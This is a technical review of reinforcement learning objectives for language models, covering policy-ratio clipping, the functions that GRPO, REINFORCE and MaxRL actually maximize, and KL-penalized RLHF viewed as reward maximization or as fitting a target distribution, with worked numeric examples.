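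Even before the first update, the same weights can produce slightly different probabilities during generation and training, because developers usually use a different program for each and the two programs differ numerically. Zheng and colleagues studied this in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. They generated responses at lower numerical precision to make the differences larger.

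With one update per batch, the basic policy gradient with ratios that correct for the numerical differences worked best. Without the correction, training collapsed quickly. Dividing each response's objective by its length, as some popular algorithms do, lowered the final scores. Splitting each batch into two or four updates made training unstable unless it used both clipping and "Routing Replay", which makes the training program use the experts chosen earlier for the same tokens.

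Zheng and colleagues conclude that an objective has to preserve the first-order approximation for training to be stable and effective. Most of their results fit this, but training with length normalization, which breaks the approximation, was still stable. Routing Replay brings the old and new probabilities closer together, but it does this by training the model with experts its own router might not have selected, so training optimizes a slightly different policy from the one developers will use. Routing Replay gave no benefit with one update per batch.

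### How to measure a change in a language model

According to Qi and colleagues, PPO's probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a language model has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far above the clipping limit, although the increase is less than one percentage point. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808 and clipping has no effect, although the decrease is 19 points. Qi and colleagues propose keeping PPO's rule about when to stop an update but basing it on a direct estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies. The simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

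They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so stable training should eventually reach 100% accuracy. Their method came close, while methods that did not limit the policy's movement collapsed despite a very low learning rate. To find the cause, they took one of the unstable methods and blocked only updates to poorly rewarded responses in which a token's probability had fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to stabilize training.

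The control experiments had made clipping look dispensable, while in these language-model experiments training often collapsed without a limit of some kind. The findings are compatible if what matters is how far the policy moves. Garg and colleagues report that their small learning rate alone kept the KL divergence low on the robot tasks. It did not have that effect in the language-model experiments, where differences between the generating and training programs grew during the run. (A KL penalty toward the starting model is a separate device, since the limits discussed here apply to changes since the latest batch.)

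Researchers still disagree about which policy to measure the change from. Zheng and colleagues use the probabilities that the training program recomputes from the old weights. Qi and colleagues use the probabilities with which the model generated the responses, and their method collapsed when they switched to recomputed ones. The theory supports using the generation probabilities, because the bound concerns the policy that produced the data. But Qi and colleagues go too far in saying that the limit on the change must always use them, since Zheng and colleagues trained a much larger model stably with recomputed probabilities, using Routing Replay.

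## What reinforcement learning on correct answers maximizes

When a language model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected return on a prompt is the pass rate, the probability that a sampled response is correct. Practitioners usually say they want to raise the average pass rate over many prompts, but several popular algorithms follow the gradient of a different average. This is true even with one update per batch, which makes PPO's clipping have no effect.

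### From weights on answers to an objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe what these algorithms have in common. For a prompt $x$, the program samples $M$ responses, checks them, gives each response $y_i$ a weight $Z_i$ and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} Z_i\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

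This looks like a supervised learning update, except that the model wrote the examples. Designers usually justify their choice of weights as a way to reduce noise. Davis and Recht show that the choice also determines which function training maximizes.

Write $p$ for the pass rate on the prompt. Suppose the weight of a response depends only on whether it is correct and on $s$, the number of correct responses among the other $M-1$. Call the weight $b_s$ if the response is correct and $a_s$ if it is wrong. The correct responses have a total probability of $p$ and the wrong ones $1-p$, so for a fixed $s$ the expected contribution of one response is

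$$b_s\nabla p + a_s\nabla(1-p) = (b_s - a_s)\nabla p$$

Averaging over $s$, which follows a binomial distribution, gives an expected update of $h'(p)\nabla p$, where

$$h'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{M-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{M-1-s}$$

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of $h(p)$. Over many prompts, training therefore follows the gradient of the average of $h(p)$.

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. With these weights, $h'(p) = 1$ and $h(t) = t$, so REINFORCE maximizes the average pass rate. Subtracting the group's average reward from each reward, a common way to reduce noise, only multiplies $h$ by a constant.

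Rejection sampling discards the wrong responses and averages the gradients of the correct ones, so $b_s = M/(s+1)$ and $a_s = 0$. The sum then simplifies to $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$. For large $M$ this approaches $1/p$, the slope of $\ln p$.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard algorithm for training reasoning models, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups, $h'(p)$ approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant would bring $h$ closer to $t$.

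Suppose one of eight responses is correct. After subtracting the average reward, REINFORCE gives the correct response a weight of 0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and −0.38. Dividing by the average reward instead gives 7 and −1. In all three cases, the correct response has seven times the weight of a wrong one, with the opposite sign, so the updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. The length matters because the program adds up the updates from many prompts.

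### How much each prompt counts

The table shows $h'(p)$, which is how much a small increase in a prompt's pass rate adds to the objective.

| $h(t)$ | Pass rate 0.1 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ln t$ (rejection sampling, large groups) | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{t}$ (GRPO, large groups) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

With the logarithm, a gain of one percentage point counts nine times as much at a pass rate of 0.1 as at 0.9. With the arcsine, the same gain counts equally at those two pass rates and least at 0.5.

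Small groups weaken the emphasis on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 1%, the weight is 100 for the logarithm and 10 for the arcsine. But with 16 responses per prompt, there is an 85% chance that none is correct, in which case neither rejection sampling nor GRPO makes an update. Their actual weights are 14.9 and about 3.7, respectively.

These functions can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has a pass rate of 0.5 on each of two prompts, while model B has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.15.

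| Average of | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.500 | 0.525 | B |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{t}$ | 1.571 | 1.647 | B |
| $\ln t$ | −0.693 | −1.001 | A |

Someone who asks each question once would do better with B. If a test can identify correct responses, Best-of-N sampling changes the ranking. The relevant measure is then pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. With two responses, A succeeds 75% of the time and B 63%.

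### Expected reward as an approximation to likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., February 2026) argues that the principled objective for a reasoning model is the logarithm of its pass rate, the probability that it gives the right answer. Cross-entropy training does the same for an image classifier, maximizing the logarithm of the probability that it gives the right label. But a reasoning model reaches its answer by sampling a chain of reasoning, and a program cannot differentiate through the sampling. The paper argues that people use reinforcement learning to get around this obstacle, not because expected reward is a better objective.

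They support the argument with a series:

$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ responses all fail, or one minus pass@$k$. Keeping only the first term leaves $p - 1$, which has the same gradient as the pass rate. Tajwar and colleagues therefore describe expected reward as a first-order approximation to the log-likelihood. The approximation is close for easy prompts but not for hard ones. At $p = 0.9$ the first term is −0.100 and the logarithm is −0.105, while at $p = 0.1$ they are −0.9 and −2.303.

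Their method, MaxRL, keeps the first $T$ terms. To estimate the gradient, it samples $N$ responses, adds up the gradients of the $K$ correct ones and divides by $K$, where REINFORCE would divide by $N$. If at least one response is correct, this average has an expected value of $\nabla\ln p$. The probability of getting at least one is $1-(1-p)^N$, and the product of the two is exactly the gradient of the series cut off at $T = N$. Sampling more responses therefore has a different effect in the two methods. REINFORCE gets a less noisy estimate of the same gradient, while MaxRL also gets an objective closer to the logarithm. (In practice, MaxRL subtracts the average gradient of all the responses and skips prompts without a correct one, which makes $T = N-1$.)

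Before that subtraction, this is the same estimator as the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht analysed four months earlier. Tajwar and colleagues describe the earlier analysis as asymptotic, but it includes a formula for $h$ that is exact for every group size and equals the truncated series plus a constant. The two groups agree about what the algorithm maximizes but disagree about whether there is a reason to maximize it, and only Tajwar and colleagues test the question in training.

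### MaxRL in training

Image classification allows a direct comparison with exact maximum likelihood, because computing cross-entropy there requires no sampling. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet from scratch by sampling labels from its predicted probabilities and rewarding correct ones. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training. GRPO did worse, and REINFORCE hardly improved. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for GRPO and REINFORCE.

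REINFORCE failed because its expected updates started out about a thousandth as large as those of cross-entropy. The gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\ln p$, and an untrained network gives the right label out of 1,000 a probability of about 0.001. Pretrained language models usually start with much higher pass rates, so the problem is smaller for them than in this experiment.

For tasks where exact likelihood is unavailable, they trained a model with three million parameters to find routes through mazes, and a language model with 360 million parameters to solve the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Mazes rarely repeated during training, while the language model made 50 passes over its training problems. PKPO in the table directly maximizes pass@$k$, here with $k = 16$. The entries are success rates, in percent, on new problems.

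| Training | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL had the highest average pass rate (pass@1), although it is not trained to maximize that average. On GSM8K, a version of REINFORCE that is trained to maximize it reached only 27.5%. MaxRL also had a higher pass@16 than PKPO on both tasks. But MaxRL was slower at first. On GSM8K, the other two standard methods peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

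The largest experiments trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1. The claimed gain of up to 20 times in "test-time scaling efficiency" refers to repeated sampling. With a twentyfold gain, a MaxRL-trained model needs 100 responses to reach the pass@$k$ that a GRPO-trained model reaches with 2,000. Gains ranged from 2.3 to 19.2 times on the main benchmarks and reached 20.5 times on an additional one.

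These figures assume a perfect verifier that picks out the correct response. Formal proof checkers come close, but many users have no comparable verifier. When Tajwar and colleagues instead took the most common answer from thousands of responses, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% on AIME 2025 with MaxRL and 23.3% with GRPO, a difference of one problem out of 30. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the scores were 14.0% and 7.0%.

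Step size may also explain part of the advantage. Zheng (2026) notes in *RL2ML* that changing the weights changes the length of each update, so longer steps can look like a better objective when methods are compared at one learning rate. Tajwar and colleagues used the same learning rate for MaxRL and GRPO in the language model experiments, and MaxRL produced larger gradients. An optimizer that rescales gradients would offset some of this difference, but MaxRL's higher final scores after long training are harder to explain by step size alone.

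Zheng also studies a family of weights $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward and $\gamma = 1$ gives the logarithm. For updates of equal length, the best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, how easily each prompt's pass rate changes and how noisy the estimates are, so the logarithm is not always best. Zheng supports this with mathematics and a stylized example, not training runs.

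### Which quantity is the surrogate?

Tajwar and colleagues reverse the usual roles of log loss and the error rate by treating the log-likelihood as the objective and expected reward as an approximation to it. Their series can't establish that order, because one can also expand the pass rate in terms of its logarithm:

$$p = e^{\ln p} = 1 + \ln p + \frac{(\ln p)^2}{2} + \cdots$$

Truncating this series after the linear term makes the log-likelihood a first-order approximation to expected reward. This relationship doesn't determine which of the two is the real aim.

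Davis and Recht write that they "do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity". They also object that the logarithm has no natural interpretation as maximum likelihood unless a prompt has only one correct answer. This objection is weak for a mathematics problem with a single final answer, because the pass rate is then the model's total probability for that answer over all chains of reasoning that lead to it. It is stronger for mazes with several valid routes, or for programming, where very different programs can be correct. In these cases, the logarithm of the pass rate rewards the model for putting probability on any correct answer, which differs from fitting a set of labelled examples.

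The experiments give a practical reason to use the logarithm, but not necessarily a reason to want it for its own sake. Expected reward has a usable slope, unlike a classifier's error rate, so the original reason for using a surrogate doesn't apply, but the slope is tiny for prompts the model rarely solves. If MaxRL gives a higher average pass rate on new problems, a developer who wants a high pass rate should consider using it, and the logarithm is then a surrogate for the pass rate in the ordinary sense.

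Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between log loss and hinge loss, where neither is best for every task. The advice is reasonable, but the comparison omits that $h(t) = t$ gives exactly the average pass rate developers say they want, while neither log loss nor hinge loss is the error rate. Someone who chooses another $h$ needs a reason, such as faster learning on hard prompts or an interest in pass@$k$.

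Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, call $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ a surrogate reward for the 0/1 reward. They also study a variant of GRPO that multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of wrong responses, so that training concentrates on harder prompts. With large groups, it maximizes

$$\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If the target is the pass rate, one can read the first term as GRPO's surrogate and the second as a regularizer, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and discourages the model from fitting easy prompts too closely. But the whole expression is also an increasing function of pass@2, so if pass@2 is the target, the expression is a surrogate for it and contains no regularizer. The weights in the code determine $h$, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues conclude that its interpretation depends on which metric one takes as the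 target.

### When the choice stops mattering

With one prompt, the policy with the highest pass rate maximizes every increasing $h$. The updates also point in the same direction for every such $h$, as in the example with eight responses, so changing $h$ changes only the size of the steps. With many prompts, the choice of $h$ doesn't affect the optimum if the model can solve all of them with certainty, because a pass rate of 1 on every prompt maximizes the average of any increasing $h$. Davis and Recht mention both cases and note that $h$ may still affect how training reaches the optimum.

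The optimum depends on $h$ when raising the pass rate on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose a small model with a pass rate of $a$ on one prompt can reach at most $0.5(1-a)$ on another. The average pass rate and the average arcsine are both highest at $a = 1$, where the model always solves the first prompt and never the second. The average logarithm is highest at $a = 0.5$, where the pass rates are 0.5 and 0.25. Moving from $a = 1$ to $a = 0.5$ lowers the average pass rate from 0.5 to 0.375 but raises the average pass@2 from 0.5 to 0.59.

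In practice, thousands of prompts share one set of weights, and training stops after a limited number of updates, when the model still fails many of them. Even a model large enough to solve every prompt may therefore reach a different result depending on $h$. In the GSM8K experiment, GRPO and the REINFORCE variant moved most training prompts towards a pass rate of 0 or 1 over the 50 passes, while MaxRL kept them spread across the whole range. Competition between prompts may not be the only cause. A prompt with no correct response in its group produces no update under any of these methods, so the model can stop learning from it.

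## Reward with a KL penalty as maximization or as fitting a distribution

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a summary is clear or a reply is tactful. For tasks like these, developers train a network to predict which responses people prefer and use its scores as the reward. They usually also penalize the model being trained for moving away from its initial version. Maximizing the penalized reward is algebraically equivalent to fitting a particular probability distribution, so the aim of this training could be either to maximize that reward or to fit that distribution.

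### From comparisons to a reward

The procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, which gives the starting model $\pi_0$. This model then writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and people choose the better response in each pair. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

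$$\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Training the reward model minimizes the logistic loss, where the margin is the preferred response's reward minus the other response's reward. If 51% of people prefer "coffee" to "tea", the loss is lowest when the reward for "coffee" is higher by $\ln(51/49) \approx 0.04$. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the loss.

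In the third step, the developers train a policy $\pi$, often with PPO, to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model. Without the penalty, the best policy would always suggest coffee, even though the two rewards differ by only 0.04. The penalty also limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model.

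### The same objective written two ways

For a single prompt, we can write $J$ as a sum over responses and combine its two terms:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last expression looks like a KL divergence, but the quantities $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a probability distribution:

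$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximizing $J$ is the same as minimizing the divergence from $\pi^*$, and the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the products $\pi_0 e^{r}$ are 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to 2.793. Dividing each product by this sum gives the optimum, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The table compares three policies.

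| Policy | Expected reward | KL from $\pi_0$ | $J$ | KL from $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Always the third response | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| $\pi^*$ | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 1.027, or $\ln Z$, in every row. Always giving the best response is worse by this measure than leaving the model unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the third response has more than 99.9% probability at the optimum.

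This equivalence is much stronger than the consistency of log loss with the error rate, which concerns only the minimum. Here the two objectives differ only by a constant and a positive factor, so they rank all policies in the same order and their gradients point in the same direction everywhere. No one can therefore tell from training which of the two a developer has in mind.

### Reward as the aim or a distribution as the aim

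When the objective is read as maximization, developers want reward, and the KL penalty restrains the policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty this way, saying that maximizing expected return pushes the policy towards a few outcomes and the KL term only opposes that push.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue for viewing the objective as fitting a distribution. They treat $\pi_0$ as a prior distribution over responses and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence that a response is good. The aim is the posterior, $\pi^*$, and reinforcement learning is one way to approximate it.

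To make the Bayesian reading concrete, we can subtract 2 from each reward in the example, which leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged, and treat $e^{r-2}$ as the probability that a reviewer accepts a response. This probability is 0.135, 0.368 or 1 for the three responses. The reviewer accepts about 38% of responses sampled from the starting model. The accepted responses have exactly the distribution $\pi^*$, so this filtering produces the optimum of $J$ without training or maximizing anything.

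Korbak and colleagues argue that plain reward maximization would be wrong even with a perfect reward. If one text had the highest reward, the best policy would write only that text, which nobody wants from a language model. They add that maximizing reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it fits a distribution.

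The first argument is good for open-ended writing. The second shows less than they claim, because the target distributions in those other methods also encode what people prefer. Fitting $\pi_0$ alone would leave the model unchanged. The comparison therefore shows that reinforcement learning is dispensable, but not that reward is. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's (2024) thesis, makes the more modest claim that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. For example, a developer may want half of a model's random digits to be even. This is a property of the whole distribution, and no fixed reward for single digits makes that mix the unique maximum of expected reward.

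The inference reading has also led to new methods. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) sample from $\pi^*$ when the model is available only through a company's interface, so they cannot change its weights. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, estimate how much reward each is likely to collect, and periodically drop unpromising runs and duplicate promising ones. With more copies, the weighted runs come closer to a sample from $\pi^*$. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat GRPO training of models whose weights they could change. Yet Hwang and colleagues note that in their experiments they may want only the single best run, and suggest keeping the one with the highest reward, which makes the posterior a means of finding reward.

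### The same optimum from a classification loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches $\pi^*$ by a third route. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. One can therefore replace the reward model with the policy itself and train on the comparisons directly. For a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

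$$\ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad m = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

This is again the logistic loss. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the third response's reward is 2 higher than the first's, so people prefer the third 88% of the time. At the starting model, $m$ is zero, which corresponds to preferring it 50% of the time. At $\pi^*$, $m$ is $\ln(0.529/0.2) - \ln(0.179/0.5) = 2$, which corresponds to 88%.

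DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons cover all the responses and the policy can represent any distribution. Their gradients differ away from that optimum. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which DPO did worse than training with a reward model, possibly because DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons while PPO trains on responses that the current policy generates.

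### When the optimum has little diversity

Dividing $\pi^*(y_1)$ by $\pi^*(y_2)$ removes $Z$ and gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that, under common settings, the optimal policy concentrates on one kind of response. Perfect training would then produce a policy with little diversity.

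A weak penalty is one cause. If two responses start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the higher-reward response becomes $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$, times as probable as the other at the optimum. Equal rewards are another cause. If two correct proofs both earn 1 and the starting model writes the first nine times as often as the second, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one, however small $\beta$ is.

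When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which response is more probable. In the three-response example, the first response starts 2.5 times as probable as the third, but the third's reward is higher by 2. The two are equally probable at the optimum when $\beta = 2/\ln 2.5 = 2.18$. The first is more probable when $\beta$ is larger than this, and the third when it is smaller.

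*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because $\pi^*$ gives a nonzero probability to every response that $\pi_0$ can produce. This is true but guarantees little, because the probability can be tiny. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first response in the example has a probability of about five in a billion.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training a three-billion-parameter model to produce 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They tried a range of penalties, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored.

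Their formula explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, $\pi^*$ keeps the starting model's ratio between 1s and 2s, so a policy that had reached it would still produce both, unless the starting model almost never wrote one of them. A run that ended with only 2s, the less probable number, cannot have reached $\pi^*$. A more likely explanation is that when the penalty is weak, $J$ is nearly the same for any mixture of 1s and 2s. If the starting model's ratio were 70:30 and $\beta$ were 0.001, always answering 1 would lower $J$ by less than 0.0004, and noise in the sampled updates could easily outweigh that. The objective explains why training didn't make the rarer answer more common, but the complete loss of one answer seems to be a failure to optimize the objective.

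The same distinction underlies the disagreement with Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attributes the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence, since minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ tends to concentrate a policy on some of the target's probable regions. If $\pi^*$ splits 70:30 between two answers and the policy always gives the first, this divergence is only 0.36, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, however, both divergences are minimized at $\pi^*$ if the model is flexible enough. They are right about the minimum, but a run that stops short of it can still lose answers in the way Kruszewski and colleagues describe.

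GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that $\pi^*$ becomes diverse. Their method, MARA, picks a threshold for good responses and takes the good response $z$ that is most probable under the starting model. Every good response $y$ then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which makes all good responses equally probable at the optimum. If the second and third responses in the example count as good and $\beta = 0.1$, the third one's reward falls from 2 to about 1.04, and each gets almost exactly half of the probability. The method therefore ignores any difference in quality above the threshold.

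With MARA, many runs on the number task produced 1s and 2s about equally often. In a test on creative questions, models trained with MARA averaged 1.45 and 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. Two of the three diversity measures also improved, but the semantic measure did not. On one drug-design task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-reward molecules, 4% more than the standard method's 6,569.

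### Matching people's preferences

Xiao and colleagues object to $\pi^*$ for a different reason. They want the model to suggest coffee 51% of the time if 51% of people prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea. With $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ does this only if the starting model gives the two drinks equal probabilities. If the starting model suggests coffee 80% of the time, $\pi^*$ suggests it 80.6% of the time. The starting model's bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

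Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\ln\pi(y)$ for each response. The average of this bonus is the policy's entropy, and the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, without the factor $\pi_0(y)$. It gives the three responses probabilities (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), compared with (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) for the KL penalty at $\beta = 1$.

Removing $\pi_0$ from the formula creates a problem, because the starting model also encodes which strings of tokens are sensible language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if each had a very low reward, together they could take up almost all the probability. Xiao and colleagues apply their method only among responses that resemble natural language, so they still need something like a prior.

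The measure of success was the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences that the reward model implies. Preference matching reduced this divergence from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. These results show that the method moves a model toward its target, but not that users are happier with the result. Matching is reasonable for a matter of taste, such as which dish a restaurant should add to its menu. But if 30% of labelers are mistaken about a factual question, few people would want the model to be wrong 30% of the time.

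### Programs that follow a different penalty

All these arguments assume that the program follows the gradient of the objective its designers wrote down. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that some widely used implementations do not. A program cannot sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the KL divergence from sampled ones. Many then differentiate this estimate, ignoring that a change in the policy also changes which responses it samples.

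The table shows the effect for a choice between two responses. The policy gives the first response a probability of 0.8, and the starting model gives each 0.5. The slopes are with respect to the policy's probability for the first response.

| Estimate for a sampled response | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ | 0.193 | 0 |
| $\ln(\pi/\pi_0) + \pi_0/\pi - 1$ | 0.193 | 1.875 |
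| $\tfrac12\left(\ln(\pi/\pi_0)\right)^2$ | 0.172 | 1.386 |
| Exact $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ | 0.193 | 1.386 |

The first estimate has the right average value, but its slope averages zero, so the penalty adds only noise. The second estimate, which GRPO uses, also has the right average value, but its average slope is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two distributions swapped. The third has the wrong average value but the right average slope. Subtracting $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the reward and treating the result as a fixed number in the policy gradient is also correct.

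Swapping the distributions changes the optimum to $\beta\pi_0(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three responses with $\beta = 1$, this gives (0.21, 0.22, 0.57). With $\beta = 0.1$, the third response gets about 95%, whereas the intended penalty would give it over 99.9%. In small simulations where Tang and Munos could compute both optima, training with the second estimate converged to the optimum for the swapped penalty. For text, penalties computed token by token add a further error because they leave out each token's effect on the divergence of later ones.

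Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out what this means for GRPO, ignoring its clipping. They look for policies that further updates would leave unchanged. Write $A(y)$ for the expected normalized advantage of a response and $\bar A$ for its average under the policy. Any response that such a policy still produces has the probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{1 - (A(y)-\bar A)/\beta}$$

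This differs from $\pi^*$ because the penalty is swapped and because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Correcting the penalty and removing the division restores the form of the RLHF optimum.

The difference affects how much the starting model can limit the result. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and let $\beta = 0.04$, the default in a popular software library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. With large groups, GRPO's solution gives the right answer a probability of at least 99.8% for any nonzero starting probability. The RLHF optimum multiplies the starting odds by $e^{25}$, or about $7\times10^{10}$. Both make the right answer nearly certain if it starts at 10%, but if it starts at $10^{-12}$, the RLHF optimum gives it only about 7%. In practice, training would never sample such a rare answer, so the difference matters more for the optimum than for a real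 run.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the policy's own probability of the outcome, and the result also depends on what the program treats as fixed. The expected value of $r/\pi$ is the sum of all the rewards, which is the same for every policy that can produce every outcome. But if the program treats $r/\pi$ as a fixed number, the expected update is $\sum_y r(y)\nabla\ln\pi(y)$, and the policy approaches probabilities proportional to the rewards, which are (0, 1/3, 2/3) in the example.

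### What could decide between the readings

We can't tell from the identity whether developers want reward or $\pi^*$, but their choices, such as the value of $\beta$, can provide evidence. Someone who wants reward and uses the penalty only because the reward model is unreliable should lower $\beta$ as the reward model improves, and remove the penalty if it becomes perfect. Someone who wants the posterior $\pi^*$ does not have this reason to lower $\beta$ or remove the penalty.

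On the inference reading, however, $\beta$ sets the strength of the evidence, so its value needs a justification. A reward trained on comparisons has a natural scale, since $e^r$, with $r$ the difference in reward between two responses, gives the odds that people prefer one to the other. With $\beta = 1$, a majority of 51 to 49 multiplies the starting odds by 1.04. With $\beta = 0.001$, it multiplies them by about $10^{17}$, as if there were a thousand independent pieces of evidence of that strength. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on such settings. A developer who tries several values of $\beta$ and keeps the one whose model users rate highest is treating $\beta$ as a means to good ratings.

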